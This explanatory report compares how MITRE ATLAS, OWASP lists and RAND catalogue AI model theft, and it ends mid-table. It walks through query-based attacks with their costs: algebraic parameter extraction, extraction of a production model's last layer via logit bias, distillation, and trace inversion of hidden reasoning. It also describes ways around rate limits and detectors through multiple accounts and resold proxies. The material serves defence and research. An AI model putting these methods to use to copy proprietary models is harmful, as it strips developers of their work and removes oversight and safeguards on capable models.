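# Model theft in MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP top-ten lists and catalogues of AI weight theft

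## What it means to steal a model, and the lists compared here

Model theft is the copying of an artificial intelligence (AI) model without its owner's permission. A thief can take the file that contains the model, or rebuild all or part of the model from its answers. Companies that train large models mostly sell access to them and keep the models on computers they own or rent, so they lose income when someone else has a copy. Theft of the most capable models may also give someone a dangerous tool to use with nobody monitoring them.

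Defenders can consult lists covering model theft from three organisations: MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government; OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a foundation whose volunteers write guidance on secure software; and RAND, an American policy research institute. Most of the specific detail in the MITRE and OWASP lists concerns attacks made through the model, such as copying it by asking it questions. Most of RAND's entries concern the developer's computers, buildings, suppliers and staff.

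### Weights and where copies of them sit

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values until the model performs well, and the finished values are the model's weights. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the weights of such a model at terabytes of storage. The architecture, which is the layout of the operations before training begins, contains far less information.

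The weights are worth stealing because a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It gives an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because more people have to know it and an engineer can leave with it memorized. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

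A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Safety training offers little protection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that people have already fine-tuned generative models (trained them a little further) to remove their guardrails. Anyone who holds the weights can try the same. The thief can also use the stolen copy offline to search for inputs that fool the original, with little chance that the developer will notice. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

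A developer rarely has just one copy to guard. RAND considered five environments:

- **Training:** the weights sit on the machines that are still adjusting them.
- **Research:** staff fine-tune trained models and experiment on them.
- **Internal deployment:** the developer runs the model for its own use.
- **Public API:** customers reach the model over the internet through an inference API, the interface that takes in their queries and returns answers. Some services also return the probabilities behind each word, or let customers fine-tune the model.
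- **Customer premises:** another organisation runs the model independently, on its own site.

RAND also mentions unplanned copies of the weights, such as backups, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher made and everyone forgot. The size of the weights helps the defender, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. It also helps that most people who work with a model never need to read the file directly, so the developer can put a copy-resistant interface between them and the weights.

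### Two routes, three results

Weight theft is the copying of a model's weights file, for example by an intruder who tricks an engineer into giving up a password and logs in to the storage server. In query-based theft, a customer without access to the weights file might open an ordinary account, send the model a few hundred thousand questions, save the answers and train another model on them.

An early draft of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a collaborative guide to AI threats and countermeasures, divides model theft more finely, into three attacks: reading the parameters from a live system, taking them from the engineering environment (a data scientist's version-control system, for example), and reverse engineering the model by using it. The first two are weight theft, and the third is query-based theft. The contributors sorted threats by where the attack happens because the countermeasures depend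 on the location.

OWASP's contributors described these as very different attacks with similar impacts. The impacts seem less similar than that, because the attacks yield different things. Someone who copies the file has the complete original model, including anything it can do that no customer has thought to ask for.

Someone who works from a model's answers may be attempting either of two things. One is parameter extraction, which means computing the weights themselves. Each answer carries a little information about the weights, so in theory enough answers would reveal them all. In practice, researchers have recovered particular components. RAND cites the embedding matrices (tables that link tokens to the numbers a model computes with) of several OpenAI models, which were extracted through typical API access. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether a whole frontier model could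 be recovered this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND left open whether a portion of the weights would be useful to a thief.

The other is distillation, the method used by the customer who saved the answers. It produces an imitation with its own weights and often a different size and architecture. The imitation may be a good one, depending on how well the collected answers and the training on them captured the original's behaviour.

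How much the difference matters depends on who is worried. In its entry on the theft of intellectual property, MITRE treats a model stolen by either route as the same loss, because the thief gets unlimited use of the service without paying for it. This is close to right for a company that earns its money from API fees, provided the imitation is good enough to replace the service. But it could be badly wrong for a government worried about a specific dangerous capability, since the danger would depend on whether the imitation kept that capability.

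The routes differ in what the thief copies, not necessarily in how the thief gets in. For example, a carefully written prompt can sometimes make an AI system run code of the attacker's choosing, an attack that RAND includes in its catalogue. If that code copies the weights file, the attack is weight theft, even though it began with a query.

### The same words for different thefts

None of this vocabulary is standard, and "extraction" is the most misleading term. RAND uses "model extraction" to mean inferring the weights from query responses. MITRE's similarly named entry, "Extract AI Model", instead describes distillation, in which the attacker collects the target's answers into a dataset and trains a separate model to mimic it.

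Terminology can vary even within one organisation's publications. RAND's own entry on distillation cites, as an example, a study of "model extraction attacks" that reproduce a model's functionality. The OWASP guide likewise uses "model extraction attack" to mean training a new model on collected inputs and outputs. Yet OWASP's top ten for language models, as SC Media summarises it, treats extraction and replication as separate items. "Model extraction via API" is the use of queries to replicate parts of a model, and "functional model replication" is the training of a competing "shadow model" on the model's outputs.

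"Exfiltration" causes similar but milder confusion. RAND's report uses the word in its ordinary security sense of getting the weights out of the place where they are stored. MITRE uses it as the name of a tactic, meaning an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and this tactic covers the theft of any AI artifact or of information about an AI system. The techniques for achieving it include "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", for conventional intrusion, and "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", for attacks through queries. "Extract AI Model" is listed under the latter, so in MITRE's sense a customer who only sends queries can exfiltrate a model. MITRE doesn't use the word consistently, though. Its entry on intellectual property describes stealing a model by exfiltration or by "Extract AI Model", as if they were alternatives.

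"Inversion" also has different meanings across sources. Counterfit, an open-source Microsoft tool that RAND cites, uses "model inversion" for the extraction of weights. In ATLAS, inverting a model means reconstructing its training data, which breaches privacy but does not steal the model.

This report uses "weight theft", "parameter extraction" and "distillation" as defined above, and calls the last two collectively "query-based theft". The table shows where each belongs in the two catalogues that use conflicting names.

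| Term | What the thief ends up with | Name in RAND's catalogue | Name in MITRE's ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The original model | No single name; most of the entries are steps towards it | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| Parameter extraction | Some of the original's weights, in theory all | Model extraction | No separate entry under Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Distillation | An imitation with its own weights | Model distillation | Extract AI Model |

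### The lists

**MITRE ATLAS** stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE dates the collection to October 2020 and officially launched the website in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). Releases are now monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, and the entries described here are from version 2026.07. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS is for security analysts and people who develop and deploy AI, and is based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its general catalogue of how intruders break into computer systems and what they do once inside.

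**The OWASP top-ten lists.** The best-known OWASP top ten for AI is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the most serious risks to software built on language models. It first came out in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and the 2025 edition dropped its separate entry for model theft. The current edition, OWASP (2026), is dated 3 August and is meant for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives who run them. OWASP also has a top ten for machine learning in general, which includes older and simpler kinds of model. OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a separate and much longer document.

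*Securing AI Model Weights* is RAND's catalogue of weight theft. RAND announced it as new in its newsletter, *Policy Currents* (2024), on 30 May 2024 and revised it lightly that June. It lists 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights or taking them, and five levels of protection. RAND wrote it for security teams at companies that build frontier models and for the policymakers who deal with those companies. A companion report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) extends the 2024 framework, without replacing it, to algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how behind a model.

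Oversight is a poor explanation for why these lists detail different routes, because each organization knew about the other route. RAND has entries for parameter extraction and distillation, and MITRE has one for conventional exfiltration, though it is only a sentence and a pointer to ATT&CK. The organizations also knew each other's work. OWASP maps its 2026 risks to ATLAS, and RAND's researchers drew on both ATT&CK and ATLAS but decided not to use either as their structure. They wanted to cover weight theft in more depth and use less terminology that would be unfamiliar outside the security industry, which explains much of RAND's emphasis. It is less clear whether MITRE and OWASP made a comparable choice or whether their emphasis followed from the attacks that people had reported and demonstrated to them.

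## Copying a model by querying it

Parameter extraction and distillation both start by querying the model and collecting its answers. Parameter extraction treats the answers as equations and solves them for the model's parameters, while distillation uses them as examples to train another model. Parameter extraction can copy a very small model completely, but on large models it has only recovered the last layer. Distillation works on a model of any size.

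### Solving a small model

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It takes d numbers about the case (x₁, x₂ and so on) and has one weight for each of them (w₁, w₂ and so on), plus a constant b. The model adds up a score s and converts it into a probability p:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

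p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Anyone who sees p can recover s, because s = ln(p / (1 − p)). The attacker chose the inputs, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent equations determine them all.

Take a model with two inputs whose secret values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Score s | Equation |
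|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the last two scores gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker has the whole model. Any three queries would work unless the three points lie on one line, in which case the third equation follows from the other two.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that models could be copied this way on the commercial services of the time, which let customers upload data, train a model and charge others for its predictions. The researchers trained the victim models in their own accounts. Copying their yes-or-no regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model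 has, not on how much data it was trained on, so a model that was expensive to train is no harder to copy than a cheap one of the same shape.

Small neural networks could also be copied, though less exactly. Their equations aren't linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, and the search can settle on a model that is slightly wrong. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries and got a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases.

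### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why none of this carries over directly to a language model. The best attacks on small networks change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, but a customer of a language model can send only whole tokens and receives answers with limited precision. Modern architectures also contain components that those attacks cannot handle, and the models are orders of magnitude larger than any that researchers had extracted before.

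Carlini and colleagues instead attacked the one step that is still linear. A language model turns a prompt into a hidden state, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W with V rows and d columns, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The product is a list of V scores (logits), one for each possible next token, and a final step converts them into probabilities.

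The vocabulary size V is much larger than the width d. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192. Every list of V scores is a mixture of the same d columns, so the scores can't all vary independently. If V were 5 and d were 2, each answer would contain five scores, but any third answer would be a mixture of the first two (unless those two were multiples of each other). An attacker who doesn't know d can collect answers until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones, then count the independent answers to get d.

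Because of rounding, no real answer is an exact mixture of earlier ones. The researchers therefore computed the singular values of the stacked answers, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On open models, where they could check the result, the drop fell within two of the true width in five of six cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width was measured as 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

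The same computation gives the attacker WG, the last layer W multiplied by an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix G. More queries can narrow G down but can't determine it completely. Carlini and colleagues proved that at least a rotation always remains unknown, because rotating the hidden state and rotating the last layer the opposite way leaves every answer unchanged.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model's output to a fixed format. A customer could also use this setting to bring unlikely tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and so work out all the scores relative to one another.

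OpenAI gave permission for the experiment in advance and afterwards confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of taking the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

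The estimates are for layers that the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. This secrecy was of limited use because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and, for less than $1,000, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

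The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or 262 million, which is about 0.4% of the total. In the 7-billion-parameter version it is about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the layer, except that its width gives a rough indication of the whole model's size. They were surprised that anyone could take precise weights from a production language model.

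According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but does not rule it out. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. The researchers wrote that the method could probably not be extended to a whole model, because a single non-linear step breaks it and every earlier layer has one.

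### How far recovery has got since

No later paper has extracted more of a commercial model's weights than that. Some papers have tried to recover the last layer completely, and others have examined what information the restricted APIs still reveal.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, worked out what it would take to narrow G down to a rotation. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker can work out the stretching from the ellipsoid's shape. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the width, and the price grows with the cube of the width. At September 2025 prices, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo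 and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid is proportional to the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but warned readers not to take the figure too seriously. They did recover the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

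Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, studied what a customer can still learn when the API reveals only the log-probability of the token it chose. Their method sends strange prompts that make the next token almost unpredictable, and repeats them until the same tokens have appeared under many prompts, which gives a smaller and noisier version of the stacked answers. Response times also give a clue to the model's depth, because deeper models take longer on long prompts.

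On 32 open models their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Given a good estimate of the width, they got the number of layers and the total number of parameters to within about 53% on average for models above three billion parameters. They recovered no weights, and the median attack consumed around 400 billion tokens. To reach a width estimate within 30% of the truth, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have. The restrictions on APIs seem to have worked fairly well, then, at least against this line of attack. (Ellis and colleagues describe logit bias as largely gone from commercial APIs, but OpenAI still documents the setting on its help pages. In 2024 the company stopped it from affecting the log-probabilities that customers see.)

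Queries can still reveal smaller details about a model. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single call are enough to tell which number format a model uses for its scores. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

Precision matters because a separate line of research, which aims to recover all of a model's weights exactly, depends on very precise answers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) describes those attacks as still limited to fairly small or simple networks, typically running on 64-bit numbers. The attacks could not handle the paper's own targets, which were larger image networks with 16-bit arithmetic.

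Theorists have meanwhile started to study how queries can recover attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for recovering a single attention head, the basic unit of that mechanism, and states that the result has no immediate implications for real systems. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this to a layer with H heads. In its queries, one token appears m times. As a function of m, the response is a sum of fractions of the form cr/(m + r), one for each head, and 2H different values of m are enough to separate them. Further queries determine which fractions belong to the same head.

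The method needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for a layer with 32 heads and a width of 4,096. A bigger obstacle is probably that the proof assumes the attacker can feed in any list of real numbers as a token and read the output exactly. No chatbot's API allows either.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, made a similar assumption but ran the attack. They targeted one feed-forward block, the other main component of a transformer layer, in small image classifiers. With 8,193 queries sent directly to the block, they closely recovered the directions of its first set of weights in 87% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of network. An outsider would need a way to query a single block, which an ordinary API doesn't provide but which might exist where a company splits a model across several machines.

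Mathematical methods for recovering a model through queries keep improving, but the access they assume is increasingly unlike what customers have. This helps explain how RAND's experts could disagree so widely about feasibility.

### Training an imitation

A distiller needs much less from the API, only plain text. The work has four steps: choosing questions, collecting the target's answers, training a student model on the pairs, and measuring how far the student falls short of the target.

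The choice of questions matters because the student learns about the topics they cover. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) describes a typical academic set-up. The questions come from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of mostly mathematics problems, and the student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The tests cover competition mathematics and programming. The researchers left out one benchmark's physics and chemistry questions because the training data had so little to do with them, which implies that they expected the student to improve mainly in subjects close to that data.

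Training then works as it does for any language model. For each token of the teacher's answer, the student computes a probability q, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to increase it. Training minimises the sum of −ln q over all the tokens in all the answers. An API that returns probabilities provides more information for training, because it also shows which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce.

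Carlini and colleagues separate two measures of how close a copy comes to the original: accuracy, which is how well it does the job, and fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the original. Hasan and Vassilev's experiment shows that the two can differ. They built substitutes for the block they had attacked and put them back into the classifiers. Accuracy fell by at most 1.24 percentage points, but the classifiers agreed with the originals on only a little over 92% of images. Everything outside that one block was still the original model, so a student trained from scratch would have to reproduce more of the model to get as close.

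Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement for a paid service. Fidelity is harder to get, but an attacker needs it to work out offline which inputs will fool the original.

#### How much text it takes

A distiller who collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each has ten billion tokens, or about 40 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, at least 25 times as much. An alarm for unusually large transfers is also little use against distillation, because the provider's normal business is sending answers to customers all day.

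By RAND's estimate of running costs, a developer would spend less than $50,000 to generate those ten billion tokens. A customer would presumably pay more, but the bill would still be small compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The distiller also has to pay for a student model and its training. Ellis and colleagues' median attack used 40 times as many tokens to roughly estimate a model's dimensions.

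The small size of the text also limits what distillation can do. Forty gigabytes of text can't determine a terabyte of arbitrary weights, so most of a good student model's knowledge has to come from its own earlier training. The answers mainly train it to use that knowledge as the teacher does. This is presumably why researchers start with a student that is already competent.

#### What reasoning adds

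Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines this reasoning trace as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by the final answer. A trace is much more useful than an answer alone for training another model, because it also shows how to reach the answer. Many providers therefore hide the full trace and show customers only a short summary.

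Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether hiding a model's reasoning trace protects its reasoning. They trained "trace inversion" models, which take a question, the target's answer and any summary of its reasoning, and generate a detailed chain of reasoning that could have led to the answer. Where real traces were available for comparison, the generated ones overlapped with them heavily. Students trained on the generated traces reasoned substantially better, even when the target was stronger than both the student and the inversion model, which is the case most relevant to theft.

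Whether the invented trace resembles the real one may not matter much. *TraceForge* (2026) examines whether a student learns more from a trace written in the style of the student's own model family than from the teacher's original. If it does, a distiller would have reason to rewrite the traces even when the provider leaves them visible. The paper also cites work that recovered the protected reasoning itself by moving encrypted blocks from one model to another.

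Traces also have limits as teaching material. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that a student trained only on a teacher's reasoning about how to summarise a court opinion, without the summaries, often kept reasoning when asked for a summary. This shows how literally a student copies the form of its training examples. The researchers got round the problem by keeping the ordinary request for a summary in those examples.

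#### What a student misses

A student can miss much more than that without anyone noticing. It gets no direct training in anything the distiller didn't think to ask about or the teacher refused to answer. For example, a model that reliably declines questions about building weapons gives a distiller little to train on in that area. A student with a small fraction of the teacher's parameters may also lack the capacity for everything the teacher can do.

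The remaining gap for the best commercial models is hard to measure in public research. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict reverse engineering, automated collection of outputs or training competing models on those outputs. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* gives those restrictions as its reason for distilling only from open models, though Zhang and colleagues did distil from proprietary ones. The companies behind the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 had less reason than researchers to publish their results.

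### What defences achieve

#### Coarser outputs

The obvious defence against parameter extraction is to return less precise information. Tramèr and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the service returns only its decision and no probability. Their attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Extracting one of their larger regression models took 530 queries when the service returned probabilities, and even 100 times as many would have cost only about $27 at Google's minimum rate.

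Copying a large model takes more queries to begin with, so the same kind of multiplier adds more of them. Carlini and colleagues' best attack needed a quarter of a query per score when it could combine log-probabilities with logit bias, and 3.7 queries per score without log-probabilities, about 15 times as many. They calculated that the theoretical minimum without log-probabilities was only about one query per score lower, which suggests that better methods won't reduce the number of queries much.

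Rounding the outputs or adding noise is less dependable. Both greatly reduced what Hasan and Vassilev recovered with an unchanged attack. But when they took larger steps between neighbouring queries, so that the real differences stood out from the noise, the match between the recovered and true directions rose again to 0.91–0.92, where 1 is perfect. A developer who tests a defence against only one fixed attack could easily miss this weakness.

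All of these measures affect honest customers. Removing logit bias takes away a useful tool, and noise makes the outputs worse. Carlini and colleagues suggested instead replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not use, which would keep some of its function and still stop their attack.

The researchers also considered changing the model instead of the API. A developer could split the last layer in two with a non-linear step in between, but the extra layer would have more weights than the square of the vocabulary size. With GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that is over ten billion. Disguising the model's width would add fewer weights. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding fake dimensions filled with random noise.

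Another approach is to train the model so that its weights are harder to solve for. Kurian and Aysu described one such method, Train to Defend, as the first defence against exact parameter extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that breaks it.

Coarser outputs do little against distillation, because customers are paying for the text itself. Reasoning traces are the only thing a provider can withhold without making the answer worse, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding them slows distillation but doesn't stop it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes altering the traces instead of hiding them. A distiller might discard the altered traces and generate new ones from the answers, in which case altering the traces would protect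 the provider about as much as hiding them.

#### Rate limits

No sensible limit on the number of queries would stop an attacker who needs only 41. For language models, Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of logit-bias queries that a provider accepts about any one prompt, because their attack has to obtain at least d scores for every prompt. They found that a cap that depended on the model's width would reveal the width. The provider would also have to record everyone's queries and pool the records across accounts, since an attacker can open more than one, and this would create a privacy risk.

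A distiller can also get around an ordinary limit by opening more accounts. Ten million questions spread over a thousand accounts is 10,000 each, which a busy corporate customer could send legitimately. A limit low enough to stop this would drive away some of the provider's best customers. An ordinary limit can still slow a distiller down, and it forces them to run many accounts, which may leave traces in payment details and network addresses.

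#### Detecting suspicious queries

Parameter extraction tends to involve unusual queries. Few real customers query a model as Ellis and colleagues did, using prompts that drew on emoji, Braille, mathematical symbols and several alphabets, with each prompt repeated many times. Researchers have proposed detectors for model stealing since at least 2019, but Carlini and colleagues warn that such defences are often vulnerable to attack themselves and that a robust one would have to improve on the state of the art.

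A distiller's questions are harder to pick out, because the best ones for training a student are the ones that real users ask. The evidence is therefore more likely to be in the pattern across many accounts (the volume, the steady pace, the systematic coverage of a subject) than in any single query. Wrongly blocking a company that is running a large but legitimate evaluation might also be a great loss to the provider, unlike wrongly blocking someone who sends random Braille.

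#### Watermarks

A watermark might help to prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider slightly biases the model's choice of words according to a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can test for it statistically. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the provider has to build the watermark in deliberately and that the test needs evidence from many tokens. They also mention that some developers have trained a watermark into a model's weights, so that it appears without any special procedure for choosing words. That suggests a student model could pick up a watermark from its teacher's text. But a dispute would probably depend on whether enough of the watermark survives if the distiller paraphrases the answers or mixes in other data.

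Finlayson and colleagues' ellipsoid is a natural signature that needs no preparation. In their tests, an output's distance from each model's ellipsoid reliably identified its source, and even distinguished a finished model from a version saved slightly earlier in training. The signature can't expose distillation, because a student model has its own last layer and therefore its own ellipsoid. It could expose a stolen weights file run unchanged, provided that the thief's service returns log-probabilities. But because the ellipsoid is so sensitive to changes in the model, a little further training of the right weights would erase the signature.

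## How MITRE ATLAS records model theft

ATLAS has an entry for distillation but none for parameter extraction. It also has entries for most of the steps that lead to a stolen weights file, although several are very short because MITRE leaves ordinary intrusion to ATT&CK. Six of the case studies clearly involve taking a model, three by each route. Only one of the six was a real attack, and it was a distillation campaign.

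### How the parts fit together

Every technique in ATLAS belongs to at least one tactic, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of the same method and add a suffix to its identifier. For example, Exfiltration via AI Inference API is AML.T0024, and its sub-techniques run from AML.T0024.000 to AML.T0024.002. MITRE links mitigations, or countermeasures, to the techniques they should make harder.

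Each case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each labelled with a technique and the tactic it served. In the first case study in the file, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tried to get malicious web traffic past a detection model. They found a paper about a similar detector (Reconnaissance), acquired the headers of about 60 million packets (Resource Development) and trained a stand-in for the target (AI Attack Staging). Then they removed header fields that malware traffic doesn't usually need and tested the altered packets on the model, which classified them as benign (Defense Evasion). The stand-in doesn't count as a stolen model, because the researchers trained it on separate data rather than on the target's outputs.

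ATLAS has grown quickly. The table compares version 5.0.0, for which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the totals, with version 2026.07.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 68 |

Few of the new techniques concern theft. Most are attacks on AI agents (models that can use tools such as email or a web browser) or ordinary intrusion methods that also appear in ATT&CK.

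Outsiders can propose additions to ATLAS. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) made this easier through a project with companies including Siemens and Standard Chartered, which built new workflows for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, according to CTID's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026). New material can be added quickly. Anthropic reported on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies had been distilling its Claude models, and MITRE created a case study about it on 31 March.

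#### What the maturity labels mean

Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 and defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Judging by how MITRE applies the two higher grades, a "demonstrated" technique has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real incident. "Feasible" is probably also the minimum for inclusion in ATLAS, so a technique that nobody has made work would be left out.

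Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, 68 are labeled realized, 92 demonstrated and 18 feasible. Website users can filter the matrix by these labels to separate mature threats from emerging ones.

A low grade from MITRE isn't good evidence that nobody has used a technique. MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as merely feasible, even though its description of the technique refers to businesses that lost money this way and cites an engineering firm's reported loss of $25 million. Perhaps the grade reflects only incidents that have their own ATLAS case study.

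A high grade can also mislead, because it applies to the whole entry. Exfiltration via Cyber Means is graded "realized", but the entry covers the theft of any AI artifact "or other information", and no stolen weights file appears in any of the 18 incident summaries. The grade may be based on incidents like LAMEHUG, in which Russian state-backed hackers used malware to collect files from Ukrainian targets.

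### Entries for theft through queries

The query route begins with access that the provider sells to the public. AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040, realized) covers attackers who reach a model through legitimate use of its API. MITRE lists several ways they could use this access, such as identifying the type of model, testing an attack, or feeding the system harmful data. The list doesn't include theft, although the entry for distillation refers to this one.

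A related entry, AI-Enabled Product or Service, covers people who reach a model through a product built on it. The product's logs or metadata may reveal details about the model.

Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024, realized) has three sub-techniques:

- Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000, feasible) means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001, feasible) means reconstructing training data from the confidence scores that an API returns.
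- Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002, realized) means distillation.

Of the three sub-techniques, only Extract AI Model takes the model itself. It is presumably why the parent entry is marked "realized", since the other two are marked only "feasible".

Parameter extraction doesn't fit any of these well, because it doesn't involve training a separate model. The nearest match for the first part of Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models is Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063), which covers scores that an API returns even though users don't need them. But MITRE describes using those scores to find weaknesses in a model and develop attacks, and doesn't mention computing the model's weights from them.

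Distillation appears twice in ATLAS. Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001, demonstrated) describes the same procedure as Extract AI Model in almost the same words, but attackers extract a model to use it without paying, whereas they train a proxy to practise on it, usually to find inputs that will fool the original. Separate entries make sense in a catalogue organised by attackers' aims, but anyone who searches only the Exfiltration tactic for copied models will miss Train Proxy via Replication.

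In March 2026, MITRE added an entry for AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005, realized), commercial services that resell access to models such as those of the frontier developers. A distiller who buys from one sends queries through many accounts on several cloud platforms, mixed in with other customers' traffic, which makes the queries hard to detect and block. Some of the resold access comes from "LLM jacking", in which criminals break into a victim's cloud account and use the models that the victim pays for. Distillers can also register their own accounts, which ATLAS covers under Establish Accounts (AML.T0021).

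The last step, AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004, realized), belongs to the Impact tactic and describes a result rather than a method. It covers stolen models and also stolen training data, which MITRE notes is expensive to collect and annotate.

### Entries for theft of the weights file

An intruder who wants the model file has more steps to take. They must get into the network, find the models, gather them and send them out. ATLAS has entries for nearly all of these steps. The table shows the main entries and how much of each is specific to AI.

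| Entry | Maturity | Counterpart in ATT&CK | AI-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (AML.T0052) | Realized | Phishing | How attackers use AI to deceive people |
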